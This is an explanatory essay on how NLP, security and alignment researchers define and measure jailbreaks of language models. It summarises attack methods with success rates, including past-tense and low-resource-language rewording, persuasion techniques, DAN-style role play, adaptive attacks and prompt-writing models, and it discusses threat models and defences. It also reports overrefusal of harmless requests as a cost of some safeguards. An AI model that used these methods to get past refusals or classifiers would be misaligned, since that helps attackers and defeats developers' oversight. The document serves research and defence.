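# How NLP, Security and Alignment Researchers Define and Study Jailbreaks of Language Models

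## What is a jailbreak, and which research communities study it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies that offer these models to the public, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime or with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Often it is just a message typed into the chat window, worded to avoid a refusal.

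Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), computer security, and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend) all study jailbreaks. They use the same term and many of the same examples, but define it differently. One group can consider a result a serious failure while another sees it as only a curiosity.

### From phones to chatbots

Unix-like operating systems have long let an administrator confine a program to one part of the machine, where it cannot see the rest of the files. FreeBSD, for example, has had such a feature, called "jail", since around 2000. Breaking out of such a confinement was probably the original jailbreak. The word became popular with the iPhone. Within days of the first phone going on sale in 2007, developers released a tool that removed Apple's restrictions. Owners went on to use such tools to change the background image, for example,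 or to install pirated software illegally. In security terms, jailbreaking a phone is privilege escalation, because the user gains rights over the system that the vendor had withheld.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The chatbot refused some requests, such as explaining how to hotwire a car, but users got past the refusals in less than a day, according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). This LessWrong post, which is also kept in the AI Incident Database, collected the "jailbreaking methods" then in circulation. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) report in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* that bloggers first wrote of "prompt injection" and then used "jailbreak" for the same thing. Reddit users spread the new word along with a famous example named DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Researchers started to distinguish the two terms only later.

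The comparison with phones is loose, because jailbreaking an iPhone changes its software, while a ChatGPT user changes nothing on OpenAI's servers, and the refusals return in a new conversation. Jailbreaking a model also takes much less skill, since it is done in ordinary language. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of the most active jailbreakers in December 2022 and January 2023. Their job titles included penetration tester, associate professor, artist and "inventory at a weed farm". Most did it out of curiosity and for fun, and some also did it because they worried about the harm these models could do. The activity had no agreed name when the interviews began. The researchers settled on "red teaming", a term from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. It now covers any deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find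 its weaknesses.

### What there is to get past

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word more accurately. Much of that text comes from the internet and covers fraud and poisons as well as cooking and tax law, so the model learns something about each. At this stage it only continues text. Given a question, it may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

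Fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on written examples of instructions with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the first model towards replies that the second scores highly. Refusal training uses the same methods, with examples in which a polite refusal follows a harmful request and ratings that favour refusing.

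A model mostly keeps the knowledge it gained in pre-training. Developers have tried to exclude harmful knowledge by cleaning the training data, or to remove it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. But attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned material, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its survey of attacks on machine learning. Cleaning the data may also make a model worse at recognising harmful text, because it has seen none. Refusal training therefore has to teach the model to decline a poisoner's question and still answer a nurse's, though both may use the same words.

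A deployed product adds layers of protection around the model. The developer usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Classifiers, often smaller models, check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. The company also monitors use by keeping logs and looking for patterns of abuse, and it can ban accounts, cap the number of queries or check who its customers are. None of these layers is fully reliable, and NIST warns that a detection system may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

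Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a recent arrangement of this sort for Claude Fable 5, which the US government put under export controls in June 2026 after learning of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, ran classifiers during each conversation and analysed misuse afterwards. It also set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets past a classifier may still reach nothing of much use to an attacker, but ordinary programmers also have harmless requests refused.

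### A working definition, and where it gives way

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model or AI system to produce what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Safeguards here include refusal training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring. This definition is deliberately loose because researchers disagree about what a jailbreak gets past, who is behind it, which outputs count, and what to compare them with. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of attacks and defences, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) complain that definitions, assumptions about the attacker and evaluation criteria "vary widely".

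Rao and colleagues take the broadest view of what a jailbreak bypasses. They define it as a deliberate attempt to make the model depart from whatever its developer intended. In their example, a user persuades an application built to translate English into Spanish to produce Hindi instead. They count this as a jailbreak, though it seems to harm no one. Vassilev, presenting NIST's classification of attacks, describes a narrower category called misuse, in which someone deliberately circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Hong and colleagues write of violating the guardrails or the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions the model should follow. They define guardrails as policies, system messages and classifiers that operate while the model is in use. This definition omits refusal training, although elsewhere in the paper they describe jailbreaks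 as bypassing the model's alignment.

A written policy can also be the standard for deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) judges every response against a standard that MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains for ordinary safety testing. This makes models from different companies comparable, but a response can violate that standard without violating the developer's own rules. Anthropic is concerned with the whole system. From that perspective, a prompt fails if it gets past the refusal training but a classifier then blocks the answer, although someone studying refusal training would count the same prompt as a success.

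Most definitions of a jailbreak assume intent. Rao and colleagues write of "malicious" text, and Hong and colleagues of an input "specifically crafted" to break the rules. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed fit the second description far better than the first. But Hong and colleagues also cite work in which translating a request into a language with little training data weakened the safeguards, so users could cause a jailbreak without trying to. It seems odd for whether something counts as a jailbreak to depend on the user's intent when the text and the reply might be identical, though intent matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to ban the account.

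Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. Those attacks have a fairly clear test, such as whether a change too small to matter to a human eye makes the program mistake a cat for a dog. Jailbreaks have no such test because harmful content "has no formal definition", according to *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models. Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases, but such a reply may not be harmful, and even a harmful one may contain nothing that works. Later studies mostly use another language model to judge the reply, which moves the problem of defining harm into that model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automated judges and finds that they apply different definitions of success.

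The choice of baseline is easier to overlook. A model that gives an unsafe answer to a disguised request might have given one to the plain request too, in which case the disguise achieved nothing. Maple and colleagues therefore send each request to the model twice, once plain and once disguised. Across eight models with downloadable weights, 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones drew an unsafe response. They attribute the difference of 7.57 percentage points, less than half of the higher figure, to the jailbreaks. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests, perhaps because they recognised the disguise or could not make sense of it. Anthropic uses a different baseline. It compares what an attacker can do with the jailbreak to what they could do with tools that are already available, including weaker models, and calls the difference capability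 gain. By that measure, a jailbreak that succeeds on every attempt can still give an attacker almost no advantage.

### Three communities

NLP researchers build and study programs that handle human language, and most come from computer science or linguistics. When they study a jailbreak, they tend to start by asking what in its wording changed the model's reply. They publish mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), chiefly its annual meeting and EMNLP, and the association now has a special interest group on security, SIGSEC. NLP researchers became interested in attackers fairly recently. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 80 peer-reviewed papers from NLP venues and describes NLP and cybersecurity as historically separate fields that developed their norms in isolation.

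Security researchers start by asking who the attacker is, what access they have, and whether the defence still works once the attacker understands it. These researchers are more likely to have a background in cryptography, software flaws or network defence, and they publish at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates their outlook with a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times. An attacker who finds the fault can trigger it every time, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance.

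Alignment researchers want to know what a model learns when it is trained to refuse, if a change of wording can undo the refusal. Their field grew out of worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about future systems far more capable than people. Its early research agenda was mostly about accidents and badly specified goals, and attackers were a minor concern. Most alignment researchers trained in machine learning, and some in mathematics or philosophy. They publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and much of their work appears first as a preprint, on a company's website or on the Alignment Forum.

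Researchers define "safety" and "security" differently, so the labels don't settle which field jailbreaks belong to. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks, which would put bypassing safety filters under security. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, by contrast, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Qi and colleagues found that some researchers treat security as part of safety, while others treat safety as part of security. Lin and colleagues' distinction is clear enough to be useful, but a jailbreak fits both categories because someone deliberately exploits a weakness that training left by accident.

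These are tendencies, and many people belong to more than one group. When *Summon a Demon and Bind It* came out, Stray worked at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, and Derczynski worked at a university and the chip company NVIDIA. Derczynski also co-wrote Lent and colleagues' survey of NLP papers. A group at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, has published on jailbreaks in both security and NLP venues.

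### A case to judge

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with something harmful, and the model refuses. The user disguises the request and sends it again. This time the model gives a long, fluent and confident answer, and no classifier blocks it, but the answer would be useless to anyone who followed it.

People were already arguing about such cases in 2024. Qi and colleagues report that some critics found jailbroken models' answers too naive and impractical to be dangerous. They contrast this with a security view, on which the guardrail is itself worth protecting and has plainly failed. The user in this case has only the chat window and might have found better material through a search engine. It is also unclear whether the answer is useless because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because disguising the request made the answer worse.

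## How do NLP researchers study jailbreaks as language?

NLP researchers were collecting sentences that made language software fail years before any chatbot refused a request. Most of that software did one narrow job, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable. Researchers would change a few characters or words and check whether the program's answer changed. They did this partly for security, since spammers reword their messages to get past filters, and partly to find out what the program had learned.

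### From trigger words to red teaming

Most of these attacks worked on only one sentence. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for strings that would work on any text. Given a model f and a target answer y, they searched for the trigger a that minimizes the average loss L(y, f(a; t)) over a collection of texts t. A small loss means the model assigns a high probability to the target answer. The search needed full access to a model's weights, but the triggers often worked on other models too.

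Adding three unrelated words to the start of favourable film reviews cut one program's accuracy at classifying those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A short string of gibberish led GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the string did not bypass any safeguard and was not a jailbreak.

Wallace and colleagues then asked why the triggers worked, as NLP researchers typically do. In one task, models judged whether a second sentence follows from a first. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model misclassify 99.43% of the true inferences as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. The attack appears to have exposed a shortcut that the model learned from the habits of the people who wrote the training examples.

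However, gibberish is a poor guide to what ordinary users will run into. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had one language model write fluent questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but by then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A high success rate can therefore come from exploiting a single weakness repeatedly, which is one reason NLP researchers also measure how varied their test questions are.

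### Sorting jailbreaks by linguistic form

After ChatGPT's release, users were inventing jailbreaks faster than anyone could describe them, and Rao and colleagues treated these as linguistic data. In their notation, a developer writes a prompt p for a task T, a user adds an input x, and the model M produces M(p.x), where the dot joins the two texts. The output is aligned if it carries out T. They define a jailbreak as a malicious input meant to make the output depart from T, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. Three of these researchers later chose a narrower definition in *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024). For a model meant to be helpful and harmless, a malicious prompt is a successful jailbreak if it draws a malicious response from that particular model.

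The 2023 paper sorts techniques by the level of language they exploit:

- Orthographic techniques change how the words are written, for instance with digits in place of letters, an encoding or another script.
- Lexical techniques depend on particular words or strings, including machine-made ones that descend from Wallace and colleagues' triggers.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques use sentence structure, mainly by leaving a sentence unfinished for the model to complete.
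- Semantic techniques work through the plain meaning of the text, as when a user tells the model to drop its earlier instructions.
- Pragmatic techniques rely on context beyond the literal meaning, such as role play, pleading or a harmful task inside an innocent one.

A separate classification sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be to extract hidden information, to obtain forbidden content, or just to make the application do its job badly. An attack can have several labels, so a researcher can describe a new combination without inventing a category for it.

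Rao and colleagues believe the five levels cover every attack by someone who cannot see the model's weights. That may be true, but almost any text has spelling, words, grammar, meaning and a context, so the claim is a fairly weak one. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. When they sort another team's list of attacks, they list putting the request into a poem under both orthographic and pragmatic techniques.

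They wrote 55 jailbreaks, modelled on ones from social media and videos, against applications for translation, summarisation, coding and hate speech detection. They combined 37 of these with 100 ordinary inputs each, which made 3,700 prompts. Automatic tests suggested that the most successful type was "cognitive hacking", a pragmatic technique that invents a situation in which the forbidden answer seems appropriate, as DAN does. But the two automatic tests, a set of simple programs and GPT-4, gave the same result for only 61% of outputs, so they also used human readers.

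Three computer science graduate students with NLP training annotated 800 outputs from four models. Two of them labelled each output independently, and the third settled disagreements. They judged whether the output departed from the developer's task and whether it gave the attacker what the attacker wanted. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was κ = 0.6. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and c is the share expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0.6 is respectable but still leaves considerable disagreement, often over outputs that did part of the task before obeying the attacker.

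The models ranked differently on the two questions. OPT, a large Meta model not trained to follow instructions, strayed from its task in 58% of cases, the most of the four models, but satisfied the attacker in only 11%, the fewest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%. OPT probably strayed so often because it was bad at following anyone's instructions, including the attacker's. All four models are now obsolete, but a single success rate would hide the same difference in a current model.

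### Changing one thing about the wording

Classifying jailbreaks cannot show which feature makes one work, because users usually combine several features in one prompt. Later studies therefore keep the harmful request fixed and vary one linguistic property.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied persuasion in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They compiled 40 techniques, including logical appeals, compliments and threats, from psychology, communication and marketing research. They fine-tuned a model to rewrite requests using a specified technique, and generated 33,600 versions of 42 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 refused nearly all of the original requests. Logical appeals and appeals to authority worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of request, while threats did poorly. Effectiveness also varied by topic. Logical appeals worked well for obtaining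 unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where negative emotion worked better.

In a second experiment, they kept trying techniques until one worked. Within ten rounds of all 40 techniques, they succeeded on at least 92% of 50 requests against each of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had no success against two Claude models in three rounds, so not all language models of the time shared the weakness. It is uncertain how much of the effect came from persuasion, because some of the rewritten requests supplied an innocent purpose or asked for less detail, and either change might have been enough.

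Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, made a much smaller change. They turned 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, with 20 versions of each, and counted a request as successful if any version drew a harmful answer. They repeated this with the future tense. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results for four of their models were:

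| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Comparing twenty attempts with a direct request is unfair, but even a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The future-tense versions are a useful control because they also reword the request. Rewording alone seems to explain most of the increase on GPT-4o, while nearly all of the increase on Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on the past tense.

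Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that refusal training had included too few examples in the past tense. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. With refusals at 2% of the mix, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, and the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests. Adding the missing examples removed the weakness, which is good evidence that their absence caused it.

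In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. The requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but nearly half the time in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several such languages would have succeeded on about 79% of the requests. Success rates were lower in Hmong and Guarani, largely because GPT-4's answers in those languages were more often unclear.

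Andriushchenko and Flammarion write that refusal training carries over well between languages but badly between tenses. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 79%. Perhaps refusal training carries over well only to languages with plenty of training text, which a model may represent much as it represents English.

### Do the effects last?

Developers read these papers, so an effect reported in 2023 or 2024 may since have disappeared, as part of the translation effect has. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated MultiJail, an earlier multilingual test, in ten languages on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages was within one percentage point of the rate in high-resource languages. But the low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers.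 MultiJail had also been public for years, so developers could have trained against it.

Results from West Africa are less reassuring. *LSR* (2026) reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports that attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Another model, Aya 101, appeared far safer in Yoruba than in English, but it barely understood Yoruba.

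A model that doesn't understand a jailbreak can easily be mistaken for a safe one. In their small Tamil experiment, Rao and colleagues therefore first checked whether a model had understood each jailbreak, and recorded "not applicable" if it had not. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *IndicSafeEval*, which tested six of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques in four Indian languages on five open models. Authority and logic again had the highest average success rates, at about 70%. But attacks on one model, trained mainly on Hindi and English data, succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that the model's Punjabi may have been so weak that its answers were too short or incoherent to count as harmful.

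Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested tense and language together on the then-new models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and cheating in exams, and native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. Across 1,440 responses, the unsafe share was 60.0% for requests in the present tense, 84.4% in the past and 42.8% in the future. The past tense still worked as a jailbreak 17 months after Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their paper. Hausa had no consistent effect. GPT-5.1's share of safe answers fell from 45.4% in English to 30.8% in Hausa, while Claude's rose from 37.1% to 44.6% and Gemini's hardly changed.

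The 84.4% is not comparable to the 88% for GPT-4o, because these models already answered most of the direct requests. Many of the requests were probably close to the edge of what the models' developers wanted refused. A teacher might also ask how students cheated five years ago. The difference between the rates for the two tenses is better evidence than either rate alone.

### What the approach does well

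Much of this work depends on large collections of real text. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey from an ACL venue, describes JailbreakHub, whose makers gathered more than 10,000 prompts from online communities and selected 1,405 of them. Such collections show what people actually type, which may look nothing like attacks designed by researchers.

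Classification helps researchers find gaps in these collections and can help with detection. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) condenses Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques into six categories for this purpose. But the categories depend heavily on who is sorting. Xia and colleagues first divide jailbreaks by whether the attacker can see inside the model, which is a security distinction. They then put Zeng and colleagues' work under prompts written by another language model, so their scheme has no category for persuasion.

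NLP researchers have also long checked whether people agree on a label. Said and Sani had two experts annotate 270 responses and reported a kappa of 0.692. But *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) points out that when a model gives almost no harmful answers, agreement statistics that correct for chance can fall sharply even though the raters hardly ever disagree.

Testing in many languages is perhaps the clearest contribution, because a developer who tests only in English would miss a model's failures in Yoruba. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) extends such testing to 59 languages and finds that results in English do not predict results in the others. It also pairs harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts, which makes it considerably less useful to ordinary users.

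### The fluent but useless answer

In the case from the previous section, a model refused a harmful request and then gave a long, confident and useless answer to a disguised version of it. Most NLP researchers would probably call this a successful jailbreak, because the model stopped refusing when the same request was worded differently. They would want to know what kind of disguise it was, and whether it worked on other requests and in other languages.

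Rao and colleagues' second question, whether the attacker got what they wanted, makes the case harder to judge. Strictly, the answer is no. But an annotator with a computer science degree, who can easily see that a translation is in the wrong language, may not know whether a chemical procedure would work, and would probably count a fluent answer as a success.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion encountered this with OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. Past-tense requests succeeded 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, with GPT-4 as the judge. Many of the answers were generic and less useful to an attacker. The two researchers reported these figures anyway, but argued that the field should judge usefulness more carefully.

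### Is wording the right thing to study?

Someone defending a real product might object that classifying jailbreaks by wording leaves out most of what they need to know. Rao and colleagues' lexical class includes both a phrase that anyone can copy from Reddit and a string that takes computing power and access to a model's weights to find. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 400 prompts per request in reaching their 92% success rate, and sending that many might well get an account banned. A linguistic label also doesn't show whether the attack will work next month, or whether the answer is any better than a search engine's.

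NLP researchers study wording because it is the only thing a user in a chat window can change, and the model responds to it. Refusal training fails on wordings it did not cover, so developers need to know which wordings those are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fine-tuning experiment supports this, since adding the missing past-tense examples fixed the failure. Safeguards outside the model can miss the same wordings. The filters around the o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

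This convincingly explains why a safeguard failed. It also partly addresses persistence, because researchers can repeat a linguistic test on each new generation of models. Repeated tests showed that the translation gap had narrowed for some languages, while putting requests in the past tense still worked. Studies could easily measure the attacker's effort too, by reporting the number of attempts. The 57% success rate against GPT-4o after one attempt is a better indication of that effort than the 88% after twenty. The attacker's gain is harder to measure, because judging it requires knowledge of the chemistry or the computer network in question, which annotators in NLP studies usually lack.

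## How do security researchers study jailbreaks as exploits?

Before they look at an attack, security researchers usually write a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they want, know, can access and can spend. An exploit is a way of using a flaw to do something the system's owner meant to prevent, and how much it matters depends on who could use it. A flaw that only an administrator can reach is less urgent than one open to anyone on the internet. Two studies of the same jailbreak can report very different success rates because they assume different attackers.

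### What a threat model contains

An attacker might want any forbidden answer at all, or help with one particular crime. The goal affects how much computing a jailbreak needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that this amount varies by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

Attackers with more access to a model usually also know more about it. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the replies, like any chatbot customer. A white-box attacker can also see the model's weights, which anyone can do by downloading an open model. A grey-box attacker has an intermediate level of access and may, for example, see the probability the model assigned to each word. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model.

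An attacker who has a model's weights can still use black-box attacks, which only need prompts, so extra access should never hurt. Yet white-box attacks, which use the weights, sometimes do worse in published tests. In a later version of their survey, Hong and colleagues ran 16 black-box and four white-box attacks on the same open models. On Llama-3.1 8B the white-box attacks did better on average, at 55.0% against 39.4% for the black-box attacks. On Qwen3 8B they did worse, at 30.7% against 44.0%, probably because these four methods made poor use of the weights. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why weights are hard to use well against language models. A program can adjust the pixels of an image gradually until an attack works, but text comes in separate pieces, and at the time people still found stronger attacks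 than programs did.

The budget covers attempts, computing, time and money. More attempts alone can raise the success rate, as they did for past-tense requests. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that a simple attack, repeated often enough, may match or beat a much more elaborate one, so it compares attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also gives each attack the same number of calls, because each call costs money and a run of suspicious messages may attract the company's attention.

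The computation an attack uses is harder to measure fairly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts every operation an attack performs, but acknowledges that a jailbreak copied from a website would appear to require no computation, because someone else did the work.

Attackers also differ in their tools. Some use a second language model to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues tried one such attack on Qwen3 8B with four prompt-writing models, and changing only the prompt writer raised the success rate from 27% to 61%. The most effective prompt writer was Vicuna 13B, an old model with little refusal training, which never refused to help.

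### Why assume that the attacker knows the defence?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine learning, adopts the same principle. Anyone testing a defence should assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. Relying on a secret design, known as "security through obscurity", protects a system only until someone leaks the design or discovers it by experiment. Keeping a small secret, such as a key, is acceptable, partly because the owner can replace it.

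The assumption also makes results more useful. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will withstand an ignorant one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

A test that uses only old jailbreaks is weak evidence that a defence works, because a low success rate may only mean that the developer trained the model or its filters against those jailbreaks. Security researchers therefore want defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

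Assuming that attackers have unlimited patience is still a poor basis for some practical decisions. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that defenders should make attacks require enough resources to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. That seems right for a company deciding whether to install a filter. A filter that stops casual users may be worth having even if an expert could bypass it in a day, provided the company doesn't describe it as secure against experts.

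### Measuring jailbreaks in the wild

Security researchers also measure what attackers do in practice. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the JailbreakHub collection mentioned in the previous section from 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from tags that users had added. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

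The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 had posted only one. Only 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active of them shared 36 jailbreaks over about eight months. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of these users were amateurs. Copying a prompt takes even less skill than writing one, and copying was getting easier. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, though some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts, to avoid detection.

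The study also reports 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts. Shen and colleagues calculated how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find the clusters. About 91% contained fewer than nine prompts, so the researchers focused on the 11 larger ones.

They then took five prompts from each of those 11 clusters and combined them with 30 questions that GPT-4 wrote for each of 13 scenarios prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy. Asking each combination five times gave 11 × 5 × 30 × 13 × 5 = 107,250 test samples. These samples are less varied than the total suggests, since they all come from the same 55 jailbreaks and 390 questions.

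On GPT-3.5, the average jailbreak succeeded 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%, but the model also answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak. For illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, a clear failure of the safeguards. For political lobbying, the model answered 96.7% of the plain questions and only 89.6% of the jailbroken ones. Requests such as writing a campaign email therefore didn't need a jailbreak, although Shen and colleagues call lobbying the most vulnerable of the 13 scenarios.

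Their most useful result came from running the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, which showed the effect of OpenAI's response. The average success rate was 68.5% in March, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. Success on plain questions stayed at about 41% throughout, so OpenAI had apparently made the model refuse the jailbreak prompts rather than the questions themselves. The November version refused to add one and one when the request included an old jailbreak prompt.

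Small changes to the wording of old prompts were enough to get past this defence. The most effective old prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time on the November version, and altered copies reached 85.7%. Anyone who had tested only the original prompts would have thought OpenAI had nearly solved the problem. These models are now obsolete, but the experiment still shows why a defence needs adaptive tests.

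### Two attempts at common rules

By 2025 there were so many attacks, each tested in its own way, that security researchers began writing surveys to make them comparable. Hong and colleagues published one in October 2025, and Xu, Hu and colleagues another, *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, in May 2026.

Hong and colleagues define a jailbreak by the rules it breaks, while Xu and colleagues describe it as a procedure. An attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request H that the safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The model's reply is R = M(T(H)), and the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, H) is true, meaning that R fulfils the intent of H.

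Under this definition, a prompt isn't a jailbreak if the model would have answered the question anyway, which would exclude most of Shen and colleagues' successes on political lobbying. The judge also has to compare the reply with the original request, H, rather than the disguised prompt. Hong and colleagues gave one automated judge the same replies twice. It rated 83% to 94% of them harmful when given the disguised prompt, and 3% to 18% when given the original request. Xu and colleagues' own formula for attack success rate, a few pages after their definition, gives the judge the disguised prompt, probably by mistake.

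Their threat models differ in scope. Hong and colleagues specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, budget and need to avoid detection. They also specify how the attacker interacts with the model, which may be through text that the model reads later, and describe the defender, including what the defender knows about attacks and how much delay is tolerable. They store these assumptions as machine-readable profiles so that another team can repeat a test under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues cover both black-box and white-box attackers but exclude anyone who can fine-tune the model or write the beginning of its reply. This exclusion keeps the focus on the model's own behaviour but leaves out attackers who download an open model and retrain it.

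Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral 7B. The researchers describe a leap in robustness among recent models, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.6%) fit this. But the average for Qwen3-235B, also from 2025, was 61.8%, slightly higher than for GPT-3.5. The developer's priorities seem to matter at least as much as the release date.

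They also found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys had judged attacks by success rate alone, so they added other measures, including how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) each attack used. On Llama-3 8B, the attack that used the most tokens, about 444,000, succeeded 97.0% of the time, while the one that used the fewest, about 900, succeeded 57.5% of the time.

Some of the other measures are less helpful. To see whether an attack works broadly or on only a few models, Xu and colleagues divide its success rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all of them, then square these shares and add them up. With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.1, and one that works on only one model scores 1. All 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so the index hardly separates them. They measure stability by the standard deviation of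 an attack's success rates, so an attack that always fails counts as perfectly stable.

The most effective of the five defences checked the model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. It stopped at least 96% of the successful jailbreaks from 11 of the 13 attacks, but did much worse against an attack spread over several turns of conversation and against requests in other languages. Xu and colleagues write that such defences still need testing against attacks designed to evade them, so the 96% is encouraging but not yet strong evidence that the defence works.

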